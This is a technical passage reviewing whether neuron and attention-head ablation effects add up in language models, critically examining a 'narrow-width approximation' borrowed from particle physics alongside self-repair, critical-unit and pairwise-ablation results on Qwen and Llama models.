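Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, a common test bed for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the measured interactions were essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. The compiler gives each program variable its own directions in the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Trained models don't separate their signals so cleanly, so a method that works well on compiled models may fail on trained ones.

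Liu and colleagues argue that these cross-layer terms stay small when a circuit is narrow. They estimate the terms' size from the neuron's effect relative to the total gap. They don't account for how closely w_A aligns with B's input weights, although strong alignment can make a single pair of neurons interact strongly.

### Attention

Two neurons can also interact through attention, even if they are in the same layer. Zeroing a neuron's output column removes it at every token position, which changes the information later attention blocks receive from earlier positions. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each position. It sets the weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position. If A helps to set the key at the "Eiffel" position and B helps to set the value there, the head multiplies a weight that depends on A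 by a value that depends on B.

For example, suppose the head gives "Eiffel" a weight of 0.5 with A and 0.25 without it. Suppose also that the value at that position contributes 4 to F before weighting with B and nothing without it, and that the other positions contribute nothing. The head then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to F. Removing A lowers F by 1, removing B lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. The interaction is 2 − (1 + 2) = −1 and ε is 0.5, although the feed-forward block containing both neurons is exactly additive.

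Khemais derived how a head's output responds to a small change at one earlier position. Part of the response is the change in the value multiplied by the attention weight, and the rest comes from the shift in attention, which matters only if the value at that position differs from the head's current average. Khemais also derived upper limits on the total response and checked them on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. All held, but the tighter limit was 12 to 111 times the measured response, and a limit based on the weights alone was typically more than 100,000 times too high. Limits this loose can't guarantee that two particular neurons barely interact, so experimenters still have to measure the pair.

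Khemais also ablated an attention head and a feed-forward block together in the same model, on five prompts where it must choose between two names. The two ablations interacted measurably on three of the prompts. No simple rule based on their separate effects predicted the sign of the interaction, though three cases are too few to rule one out.

### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed many of these interactions when they removed a part of a model that seemed important and little changed. Ahmad and colleagues recount this early work. Wang and colleagues (2023) found the backup heads in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later layers of Chinchilla 7B compensated when an earlier one was removed, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this self-repair to normalisation and part to a small set of neurons, and concluded that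 it probably had no single explanation.

The more recent *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the compensation directly. Removing the three primary heads of the GPT-2 circuit reduced the model's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primary heads while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. About 80% of the growth in the backups' effects remained when the normalisation scale was frozen, so rescaling explains little of it.

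Not every head labeled "backup" behaves like one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight had about the same effect whether or not the primary heads were present. When the primary heads were removed, the effect of another head grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head changed from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

Ahmad and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for neurons. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false, and measured the logit gap between the two answers. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their normal values towards their values on the opposite statement, and sometimes beyond. At each step they measured the contribution of later parts of the model, many of them single neurons.

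As the core signal weakened, a later neuron's contribution usually changed along a straight line. If self-repair were an emergency response, the contribution would stay flat until the signal failed and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, and lines fitted at three steps predicted the results at new intermediate steps fairly well. Sixteen of the 68 were relays, whose contribution weakened along with the core signal. The other 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which normally push against the core's answer and push less as the core signal weakens. One Qwen neuron's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the experimenters weakened the signal and then reversed it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

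The components whose input weights aligned best with the core's output also tended to respond most strongly, as the cross-layer formula predicts. However, alignment tracked the components' ordinary effects about equally well, which weakens this support for the formula. The study covers only one task and selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other tasks or components.

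This kind of opposition seems to be common when a model runs normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, mainly through their feed-forward blocks. When they scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, so it may matter less for the late-layer neurons that perturbation probing tends to find. It is also absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model.

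The effects of A and B add up only if the response is a flat line. A sloped line, even a straight one, means that A and B interact, and the steeper the slope, the stronger the interaction.

The straight lines also suggest how a component can look dormant without being switched off. A counterweight's contribution may have one part that doesn't depend on the core and an opposing part that does. If the two cancel in the untouched model, removing only that component has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the untouched model can always distinguish such a component from one that is irrelevant to the task. To find it, an experimenter has to remove the core and measure again.

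## The narrow-width approximation, in physics and for neurons

Liu and colleagues borrow the narrow-width approximation from particle physics to argue that neurons in different layers barely interact when their circuit is small. Physicists know how large the approximation's error should be in physics and have studied cases where it fails, so the physics version is a good standard for judging the one for neurons.

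### Unstable particles and their widths

Most heavy particles decay almost as soon as a collision produces them, so physicists detect only the decay products and work out the particle's mass from their energies and directions. Even with perfect detectors, the result would vary from one collision to the next. Over many collisions the values form a peak, called a resonance, around the particle's nominal mass M. The width of the peak at half its height is Γ, and shorter-lived particles have wider peaks. The Z boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force, has a mass of 91.19 GeV and a width of about 2.5 GeV, so roughly half of all Z bosons have masses between 89.9 and 92.4 GeV.

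If s is the square of the particle's mass in one collision, the shape of the peak follows the Breit–Wigner factor:

B(s) = 1 / ((s − M²)² + M²Γ²)

The area under this curve is π/(MΓ), a result that Berdine, Kauer and Rainwater (2008), in *Breakdown of the Narrow Width Approximation for New Physics*, take as their starting point. As Γ shrinks, the curve becomes taller and thinner, until all of its area sits at a single point:

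B(s) → (π / MΓ) · δ(s − M²)

Here δ is the Dirac delta function, an infinitely thin spike with an area of 1.

Physicists often want to know how frequently a collision produces the particle and the particle then decays in a certain way. Let P(s) be the rate of producing the particle with squared mass s. Let Γ_X(s) be the partial width, which measures how readily it decays into a particular set of products, X. Adding up the possibilities over all masses gives

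rate = (1/π) ∫ P(s) · √s Γ_X(s) · B(s) ds

Replacing B(s) with the spike leaves only the values at s = M²:

rate ≈ (1/π) · P(M²) · M Γ_X · π/(MΓ) = P(M²) · Γ_X/Γ

The total width Γ is the sum of the partial widths Γ_X, so Γ_X/Γ is the fraction of particles that decay into X, known as the branching ratio. For example, about 3.4% of Z bosons decay into an electron and a positron. To predict how often this decay happens, physicists can work out how many Z bosons the collisions produce and multiply by 0.034.

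The approximation ignores the tails of the curve. For the Z boson, about 3% of the area lies more than ten widths from the peak. The error is normally of order Γ/M, which is 2.7% for the Z boson. *Hadron Collider Tests of Neutrino Mass-Generating Mechanisms* (2015) gives a similar ratio for the W boson, 2.6%, and explains that Γ/M is roughly the square of a particle's interaction strength. Particles with narrow resonances therefore interact weakly.

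### Where the physical approximation fails

A small Γ/M is not enough on its own. Berdine and colleagues list four more conditions:

- The decay products are much lighter than the original particle.
- The collision energy is far above the particle's mass.
- Other processes with the same products don't interfere significantly.
- The Breit–Wigner factor is separable from the rest of the calculation.

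*Simulation of Finite Width Effects in Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2008) lists nearly the same conditions, and adds that physicists commonly use the approximation even when they don't strictly hold. A narrow width does make interference less of a problem. According to *Narrow-width approximation accuracy* (2008), it enhances the resonance's contribution by a factor of about M/Γ, so the resonance usually dominates.

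The narrow-width approximation is unreliable when a decay product is almost as heavy as the original particle. Replacing the peak with a spike fixes P(s) and Γ_X(s) at their values at M², which is safe only if they barely change across the peak. With a heavy product, the decay is impossible at masses slightly below M, so Γ_X(s) rises steeply from zero close to the peak. Berdine and colleagues calculated the error for the gluino, a hypothetical partner of the gluon, decaying into a quark and a hypothetical particle called a squark. In one standard scenario, the error was almost 25%, about ten times the Γ/M estimate. If m is the squark's mass and other decays supply most of the width, the corrections grow as 1/(1 − m²/M²)². This factor is 1.8 when m is half of M and 105 when m is 95% of M.

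*A threshold-improved narrow-width approximation for BSM physics* (Kauer, 2007) modifies the approximation to bring the error back to order Γ/M in such cases. Spin can also make the approximation less accurate, because it can link the directions of the decay products to how the collision produced the particle. *Narrow-width approximation limitations* notes that keeping these correlations adds corrections to the simple product.

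Berdine and colleagues observed that physicists tend to rely on a small Γ/M whether or not the other conditions hold. For example, *Decoding Heavy Top-Philic Resonances at the HL-LHC* (Boukhrouf and Belghobsi, 2026) justifies the approximation for several hypothetical particles by showing that Γ/M is below 5%. It also discusses interference, but not the masses of the decay products. In the lightest case, one product has three quarters of the original particle's mass.

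### What replaces mass and width in a language model

In the version for neurons, Γ is the number of neurons that carry a behaviour and N is the total number in the model. Liu and colleagues write that if Γ is far below N, "each neuron's effect is small relative to the total gap, making cross-terms negligible". The cross-terms are the interactions between neurons in different layers.

Liu and colleagues don't set out the whole correspondence, but it seems to be this:

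| | Z boson | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scale | Mass M = 91.19 GeV | N = 350,208 neurons |
| Width Γ | 2.5 GeV | 37 neurons |
| Condition | Γ/M is small (2.7%) | Γ/N is small (0.011%) |
| Result | Rate = production × branching ratio | Joint effect = sum of single effects |
| Expected error | About Γ/M | About one neuron's effect divided by the whole gap |

As the last row shows, the ratio that must be small is also the expected error for a particle, but not for neurons. Physicists who check the condition therefore also learn how accurate the result should be. For neurons, a Γ/N of 0.011% can't be used to estimate the error unless something connects Γ/N to the size of single effects.

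The neural version also has no equivalent of the peak. The physical approximation works because one factor varies much faster with s than the others. Circuits have no variable that plays the role of s, and the formula for additivity is a sum rather than a product. So the physics can suggest what to test in a language model, but it can't show that neurons' effects add.

### How Liu and colleagues measured circuit width

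Liu and colleagues studied one behaviour in most detail, a trained response template, which is a stock way Qwen3-4B begins certain replies. The logit gap compares tokens that open the template with tokens that open other replies. They ranked neurons by perturbation-probing score and ablated the highest-ranked ones together, in 15 group sizes from 1 to 300. For each size, they recorded how far the gap fell on 16 prompts.

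The drop per neuron was largest for a group of two, at 7% of the gap, and shrank as the group grew to include lower-ranked neurons. An S-shaped (sigmoid) curve fitted the cumulative drop well (R² = 0.98), and Liu and colleagues used it to estimate a width of about 37 neurons. They rounded this up to 50 for later experiments. Ablating the top 50 neurons lowered the gap by 64%.

The width of a sigmoid could mean the group size at which the curve reaches half its final height, or the range over which it rises. Liu and colleagues don't say which one Γ is, but they do say that the drop levels off at around 37 neurons, which suggests that Γ marks the end of the rise rather than its midpoint.

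Their other results suggest that the width is less certain than the close fit implies. In a comparison with gradient methods, ablating the top 10 neurons lowered the gap by 56%, and ablating the top 50 by 61%. On 200 prompts they had not used to find the neurons, ablating the top 10 lowered the gap by only 1.8%, the top 20 by 40%, the top 50 by 57% and the top 200 by 71%. The first results suggest a circuit of about ten neurons, and the second suggest at least 20 and perhaps many more. Liu and colleagues attribute smaller differences between their tests to the choice of prompts, but they don't explain the large one at 10 neurons.

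The drop may also never level off completely. In another experiment, which used the highest logit on each side of the gap instead of the average, the drop more than doubled between 200 and 1,000 neurons. The sigmoid fit stopped at 300 neurons, so it could not have captured this increase.

Circuit width depends on the ranking, the prompts and the choice of curve, so the figure of 37 for Qwen3-4B is best read as "a few dozen". Physicists have much less freedom in choosing Γ. *Interference effects in new physics searches* (2026) stresses that they should calculate the total width from the theory that describes the particle, rather than put it in by hand.

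### The argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. The circuit is narrow, meaning that Γ is far below N.
2. Each neuron's effect is therefore small compared with the whole gap.
3. The interaction between two neurons, as a fraction of their joint effect, is about as large as one neuron's effect divided by the whole gap.
4. Interactions are therefore negligible.

The first step is true of Qwen3-4B on any reasonable estimate of the width. Even 1,000 neurons would be only 0.3% of the total.

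The weak point is inferring small single-neuron effects from a narrow circuit. If Γ neurons share a fixed drop in the gap, each accounts for 1/Γ of it on average, so a narrower circuit has larger single effects. With a drop of 64%, the average neuron accounts for about 1.7% of the gap at a width of 37, and would account for about 13% at a width of 5.

The total number of neurons doesn't enter this calculation. If a developer added ten million neurons with all-zero output columns to Qwen3-4B, Γ/N would fall by a factor of about 30, but every effect and interaction in the model would stay the same.

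A toy model shows what this does to additivity. Suppose Γ identical neurons contribute equally to a signal x, which is 1 when all are present, and that F = x². Removing one neuron lowers x by 1/Γ, and removing two lowers it by 2/Γ. Working out the effects gives

ε = 1 / (2(Γ − 1))

| Circuit width Γ | Average share of a 64% drop | ε for a pair in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.13 |
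| 10 | 6.4% | 0.056 |
| 37 | 1.7% | 0.014 |
| 284 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Pairs of neurons from the widest circuit are the closest to additive, although the approximation's name suggests the opposite. In physics, narrowness favours the approximation because a narrow resonance belongs to a weakly interacting particle. A narrow circuit, however, concentrates a behaviour in fewer neurons, so each has a stronger influence.

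Two models for which Liu and colleagues report widths fit the 1/Γ pattern. The top 15 neurons, measured one at a time, had an average effect of 0.559 logits in Qwen3-4B, which has a width of 37, and 0.069 logits in Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 284. The width times the average effect is 20.7 for the first model and 19.6 for the second, so the effect was almost exactly inversely proportional to the width. The match is this close partly by luck, since the two models could easily have had different total effects and the top 15 neurons aren't typical of a whole circuit. Liu and colleagues also describe a circuit of only about ten cooperating neurons in a model with 2 billion parameters.

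The third step is more reasonable, because ε shrinks roughly in proportion to the neurons' contributions. But the estimate of ε leaves out how strongly one neuron's output feeds into the other's input and how nonlinear the later layers are. Ignoring these factors makes little difference in the toy model, but in a real network they could make an interaction many times larger than the estimate.

The conclusion may still be right for Qwen3-4B. The average single effect of 1.7% and the 7% per neuron for the top two both suggest small interactions, provided that the neurons are not unusually strongly connected. But the interactions would be small because the effect is spread over a few dozen neurons, not because the model has hundreds of thousands of others.

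### What a narrow circuit does guarantee

Narrowness does make single effects easier to measure. Liu and colleagues treat effects below about 0.07 logits as noise. If a circuit has a total effect of about 20 logits, as the figures for Qwen3-4B suggest, the average effect per neuron falls below this level once the circuit has about 300 neurons. The Qwen2.5-7B circuit has 284 neurons, right at this limit.

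Those 284 neurons are only about 0.05% of the model's total, so that circuit is also narrow by the stated condition. But the effects of its single neurons are too small for a useful test. The limit on what researchers can measure depends on Γ and the total effect, and N is again irrelevant.

The comparison with physics works well in this respect. A narrow resonance stands out from other processes by a factor of about M/Γ, and the neurons in a narrow circuit similarly stand out from numerical noise. In the main text, Liu and colleagues say only that the pairwise test is informative when the circuit is narrow and single effects are above the noise floor. This is more defensible than their appendix's claim that narrowness makes the interactions themselves negligible.

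A narrow circuit also makes almost all pairs of neurons in the model trivially additive. Qwen3-4B has about 61 billion possible pairs of neurons, but researchers want to know about the 666 that lie entirely within a circuit of 37 neurons. In nearly every other pair, at least one neuron has no noticeable effect on the gap, so the two usually interact very little.

A third possible benefit is that normalisation causes little interaction between neurons that supply only a small part of the residual stream's length. Most small circuits probably meet this condition, but a small number of neurons can supply a large part of it.

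The most charitable reading of the approximation is therefore a condition with two sides. The circuit must be wide enough that no neuron accounts for much of the behaviour, and narrow enough that researchers can measure what each neuron does. In symbols,

1 ≪ Γ ≪ (total effect) / (noise floor)

For Qwen3-4B, the upper limit is about 300, and a width of 37 is well below it. This version also requires the neurons to have fairly equal effects, since a single dominant neuron could interact strongly with all the others. The connections between the neurons must also be of ordinary strength, which only a direct test can show.

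### A few units that bring down a whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a possible counterexample in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They looked for the smallest set of units that a model can't do without. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero one after another until perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units.

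The collapse was often sudden. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical unit masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three.

That sequence can't show how much the units interact, because it doesn't include the effects of masking the second or third unit alone. The last unit might have caused the same collapse without the other two. But Qin and colleagues tested every combination of four critical units in two smaller models. The table gives the change in perplexity from the untouched model.

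| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | +1% to +3% | −0.2% to +1.5% |
| Any two | +6% to +10% | +3% to +5% |
| Any three | +27% to +39% | +14% to +124% |
| All four | × 88,000 | × 29,000 |

These effects are far from additive. The natural scale for adding them is log perplexity, which is the model's average prediction error per token. On this scale, ε for the six pairs is between 0.38 and 0.44 in the smaller model and between 0.40 and 0.90 in the larger one. Every interaction is positive, so losing both units in a pair always increases the error by more than the sum of the increases from losing each alone. Even with the pairwise interactions included, the effects predict little of the collapse. In the smaller model, adding up all the single effects and pairwise interactions predicts a rise in perplexity of 31%.

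Four units are a tiny fraction of either model, so a small Γ/N doesn't guarantee additivity on this measure. This doesn't refute the more charitable condition, because a four-unit circuit isn't wide enough to satisfy it.

The results are weaker evidence about the neurons Liu and colleagues tested. Qin and colleagues found most of their critical units in the output matrix of the feed-forward block and treated the gate and "up" matrices separately, so the units seem to be entries of the block's output vector rather than hidden activations. Their total of 1.1 billion units for a 72-billion-parameter model also suggests that they defined units differently, since a model of that size has only a few million hidden activations per token.

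Another problem is that perplexity, like KL divergence, can jump even if effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose the model is certain of the right token, and a wrong token is 37 logits behind. If masking each unit raises the wrong token by 12, it is 25 behind after one removal, 13 after two and 1 after three, and it is 11 ahead after four. The prediction error is practically zero after one or two removals, 0.3 after three and 11 after four. In the 1B model, the actual increases were about 0.3 for three units and 11.4 for four. This example is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a gap of 37 logits is very large and the example doesn't reproduce the measured interactions between pairs. But only measurements of the logits could rule it out.

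Normalisation is a more likely cause. Suppose four entries of the residual stream each have size 1, and the rest of the stream has a length of 0.05. The whole stream has a length of about 2. Removing one, two or three of the large entries reduces this to 1.73, 1.41 or 1, so the next normalisation at most doubles what remains. Removing all four leaves a length of 0.05, and normalisation magnifies the remainder 40 times.

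Another experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, setting the seven critical units to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million, while halving them raised it only to 6.1 and flipping their signs raised it only to 26. Flipping the signs of large entries leaves the length of the stream almost unchanged, so it would do little harm if their size is what matters. If the model mainly used the units' values as information, a reversed value should do more harm than a missing one.

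Qin and colleagues reject explanations based on normalisation. They removed the normalisation layers of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and the collapse still occurred, but each test left the other normalisation layers in place. They also report that masking changed the normalisation values by exactly zero, averaged over the layers. This is hard to reconcile with such a drastic change in the output, unless they compared the layers' learned weights, which masking doesn't affect.

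If normalisation is the cause, the experiment shows why counting neurons is a poor way to judge whether they act independently. A few neurons can be a negligible share of the model and still supply most of the residual stream's length.

### Wide layers are a different case

In research on neural networks, "width" usually means the number of neurons in a layer, which is 9,728 in Qwen3-4B. A well-known theoretical result is that neurons stop interacting as this number approaches infinity. That result doesn't support the narrow-width approximation, although both ideas use the language of quantum field theory. The relevant ratios also nearly match in Qwen3-4B, where the 37 neurons in the circuit are 0.0106% of the total and one neuron is 0.0103% of a layer. This is a coincidence, because the number of neurons in the circuit happens to be close to the number of layers, which is 36.

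Jefferson and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories*, studied this limit in simple, untrained networks with random weights. They treat each layer as a point on a lattice and the weights as links between neighbouring points. In an infinitely wide network, only correlations between pairs of neurons remain. With n neurons per layer, more complicated correlations are of order 1/n if they connect two layers and 1/n² if they connect three.

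These interactions are statistical relationships between neurons' activations across many randomly chosen networks, while the additivity test measures the effect of removing neurons from one trained network. Two neurons could be statistically independent across random networks and still interact strongly in a particular one.

The independence also has a different cause. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up small inputs from thousands of others, so no single input matters much and random variations average out. Interactions weaken because more neurons share the signal. Wider circuits were also closer to additive in the toy model. If the result applies to circuits at all, it is evidence against the idea that concentrating a behaviour in fewer neurons makes them more independent.

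Even in random networks, a large n may not be enough, because Jefferson and Ramakrishnan found signs that their expansion in 1/n breaks down when the random weights are too large. They also expect training to change the theory, because the weights would no longer vary independently at random. All the neurons in a layer of their random networks are statistically interchangeable, whereas in the trained Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 50 neurons lowered the gap by 64% and ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by only 0.2%.

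## The pairwise test and its published results

Liu and colleagues tested for interactions directly, by ablating neurons in pairs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Rank the neurons by score and take the top 15.
2. Run the untouched model on a prompt and record the logit gap, F.
3. Ablate each neuron alone and record how far F falls.
4. Ablate each pair together and record the fall again.
5. Drop the pairs whose single effects are too small to measure reliably.
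6. Compute ε for each remaining pair and take the average.

Fifteen neurons form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, so each prompt takes 121 runs: one untouched, 15 for the single neurons and 105 for the pairs. On the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues used to find the neurons, that makes 1,936 runs. These take little compute, because each run predicts only one token. But the number of runs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and 50 neurons would take 1,276 runs per prompt. Experimenters therefore need a score to choose the neurons first, and the result applies only to the neurons they chose.

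### Results on four models

Liu and colleagues tested all 105 pairs on each of four models, 420 in total. The behaviour was the trained response template in every case.

| Model | Circuit width Γ | Mean single effect (logits) | Mean ε, same layer | Mean ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 284 | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
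| Qwen3.5-2B | not given | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

Qwen3-4B had the best result, with a mean ε of 0.022 ± 0.018 over both kinds of pair, so the joint effect of a typical pair was within about 2% of the sum of its single effects. Two neurons of average strength that both increase the gap have a joint effect of about 1.1 logits, so an ε of 0.022 corresponds to an interaction of about 0.025 logits.

On the last two models in the table, ε is around 1, which would mean that interactions are as large as the joint effects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the single-neuron effects were below about 0.07 logits. They conclude that the test and single-neuron scoring in general are meaningful only for narrow circuits whose neurons have measurable effects. By this standard, the test gave a usable answer on two of the four models.

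A simple calculation supports Liu and colleagues' reading. Suppose that neither neuron in a pair has any real effect, and that the four measured values of F carry independent random errors of the same size. Then ε exceeds 1.4 half the time, and its average does not converge as more pairs are measured, because the joint effect in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. Values around 1 are unsurprising under these conditions. Liu and colleagues also write that ε is consistently lower for pairs in the same layer, but this holds only where the effects were measurable. In these two models, ε was higher for such pairs.

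The noise floor of 0.07 is more likely a description of the mean effects than a separate measurement of numerical error. Liu and colleagues say that all single effects in these two models were below 0.07, but the mean in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.069, so its 15 effects would have to be almost identical.

### The separation on Llama-3.1-8B

Liu and colleagues regard Llama-3.1-8B as the clearest test and describe it as the model where the narrow-width approximation is most clearly satisfied. The ε of its cross-layer pairs was 4.1 times that of its same-layer pairs, and they take this as confirmation that neurons in the same layer act independently. Their description is odd, because the model's cross-layer ε is ten times that of Qwen3-4B. They seem to mean that the predicted contrast between the two kinds of pair is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B is the more additive model, judged by the size of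 the interactions.

The architecture predicts the direction of the contrast, but sharing a layer may not fully explain it. Seven of the 15 neurons were in the last layer, and their 21 pairs should be close to additive anyway, because no later layer can respond to them. Pairs that share an earlier layer would be a better test.

Weak neurons may also have widened the gap. On Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5 logits. They don't mention such a filter for Llama-3.1-8B, where the 15 neurons had a mean effect of 0.186, so at most five of them could have reached 0.5. If the neurons in earlier layers were weaker than those in the last layer, noise would have raised ε more for cross-layer pairs.

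Liu and colleagues cite companion work that attributes the high cross-layer ε to attention, which can carry signals from one feed-forward block to another. They add that pair ablations on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, rule out a direct connection between the blocks. But a pair ablation reruns the whole model, so the measured interaction includes every route between the two neurons. Separating the routes would require holding the attention outputs fixed in some of the runs, preferably in Llama-3.1-8B itself.

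### How many pairs are behind the Qwen3-4B figure?

Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 105 pairs passed the filter on Qwen3-4B. At least one neuron must have had an effect above 0.5 logits, since the mean effect was 0.559. If exactly one did, 14 pairs would remain. Five such neurons would leave 60 pairs, and ten would leave 95.

The published averages suggest a low number. The overall mean of 0.022 is closer to the same-layer mean (0.020) than to the cross-layer mean (0.026), so at least half of the surviving pairs must have been in the same layer, even allowing for rounding. But only 18 of the 105 pairs in the published ranking are in the same layer, and a filter that requires one strong neuron could not raise that proportion above 36%.

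The averages fit if both neurons had to be above 0.5, and the main text can also be read that way. For example, six strong neurons with five in one layer would form ten same-layer pairs and five cross-layer pairs, and the overall mean would be exactly 0.022. At most 28 pairs could have passed this stricter filter. This is an inference from rounded averages, and it assumes that all three averages cover the same pairs. The discrepancy barely affects the size of ε, but it does affect the amount of evidence, because a result based on 15 or 28 pairs of unusually strong neurons is much narrower than one based on 105.

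It is also unclear whether the ± 0.018 is a standard deviation, which describes how much ε varies between pairs, or a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean. If it's a standard deviation, no surviving pair could have had an ε above about 0.2, which is a stronger result than the mean alone. If it's a standard error, a few pairs could have interacted strongly.

The pair that Liu and colleagues call the most strongly interacting had an ε of only 0.003. They probably mean the pair with the largest joint effect, not the highest ε, because 0.003 is below the mean. A large joint effect makes the denominator of ε large, so ε can be small even if the interaction in logits is not. The pair could also have had the largest interaction in logits, but only if its joint effect was several times that of a typical pair.

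They conclude that this pair is 99.7% additive, which is more precise than their noise floor allows. With a floor of 0.07 logits, they could distinguish an ε of 0.003 from zero only if the joint effect were about 23 logits, which is more than the whole circuit's estimated effect of 20. The result is compatible with no interaction, but the third digit of 99.7% has little meaning.

### Two further results on pairs

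In a separate test, Liu and colleagues kept the sign of each interaction. They measured 43 pairs among the top 20 neurons of Qwen3-4B and 184 pairs among the top 30 of Llama-3.2-3B, always with one neuron in an earlier layer than the other. It is again unclear how they selected the pairs, since 156 pairs among Qwen3-4B's published top 20 span different layers.

For each of 16 prompts, the pairwise test compared the sum of the interactions between pairs of neurons with a "deficit", apparently the part of the group's effect that the single effects leave unexplained. The correlation was 0.18 for Qwen3-4B and 0.20 for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper concludes that the interactions are noisy rather than coherent, meaning they don't combine into a systematic correction.

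Sixteen prompts are too few to support this, since a correlation of 0.20 measured on them is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the interactions. The largest interactions were between neurons one or two layers apart near the end of the model, where a real signal could easily pass from one to the other. But most of the top neurons are in late layers anyway, so this is weak evidence that the interactions are real.

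The other result concerns a different behaviour, whether Qwen3.5-2B corrects a false statement in the prompt. Ablating one neuron changed the outcome on one of 16 prompts, ablating another changed it on two, and ablating both changed it on five. Liu and colleagues call this effect superadditive. Counting prompts, ε would be 0.4.

A count of changed outcomes can jump when both neurons are removed, even if their effects on the logit gap add exactly, just as KL divergence can. If the gap on a prompt is 3 and each neuron contributes 2, the outcome changes only when both are removed. Liu and colleagues would need to report the logit gaps to show whether these two neurons interact.

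### What ε hides

Even with perfect measurements, the size of a violation depends on the denominator. Khemais divides the absolute interaction by the sum of the absolute single effects. This ratio was 0.066, 0.124 and 0.327 for three pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each consisting of an attention head and a feed-forward block. The interaction has a size of 1 in every row of this table, but the two ratios often disagree.

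| E(A) | E(B) | Joint effect | Interaction | ε | Khemais's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | +1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | undefined | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.00 | undefined |

Khemais's ratio is steadier when two neurons have opposite effects, as in the third and fourth rows. It fails for the fully redundant pair in the last row, but a filter on single effects would discard that pair anyway. Such a filter could also discard neurons like the six in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, each of which seems harmless to remove alone. Neither ratio can replace the interaction in logits, because each is unreliable in different cases.

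Taking the absolute value also turns noise into apparent violations. An interaction combines four measured gaps, so if each gap has an independent error of typical size σ, the interaction has an error of about 2σ. Positive and negative errors would cancel in an average of signed interactions. Once the signs are gone they can't, and two perfectly additive neurons get an average ε of about

1.6 σ / |joint effect|

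With σ at 0.015 logits, this comes to 0.021 for two average neurons in Qwen3-4B and 0.064 for two in Llama-3.1-8B. The measured same-layer values were 0.020 and 0.064. The match is partly coincidence, since the filter on Qwen3-4B favoured stronger neurons, but it means neurons in the same layer could be exactly additive in both models. Noise would have to be four times as large to explain the cross-layer value of 0.259 in Llama-3.1-8B, unless the joint effects of those pairs were much smaller.

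The order of averaging matters because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a pair of neurons has a joint effect of 1 on each of two prompts, with an interaction of +0.3 on one and −0.3 on the other. Averaging the effects over the prompts before computing ε gives 0, while computing ε for each prompt and then averaging gives 0.3. The first result is correct for the averaged effects, but it misses the interaction on each prompt.

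Researchers haven't agreed on how small ε needs to be, and Liu and colleagues don't propose a cut-off. A sensible one would depend on the purpose. An ε of 0.05 hardly matters when judging which of two neurons is more important, but it could matter a great deal when adding up the effects of 50 neurons, which have 1,225 pairwise interactions.

### Rounding errors

The most likely source of noise is the number format. Developers usually run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds each number to a relative precision of about 0.4%. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. The average single effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.069 logits, is about half that spacing. Averaging over tokens and prompts makes smaller differences visible, but rounding inside the network still affects every run.

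Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how much such details can change the logits of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the most affected logit by 0.28 on average. Switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention changed it by 2.08. In FP32, the more precise 32-bit format, the same switch changed no logit by more than about 0.0001.

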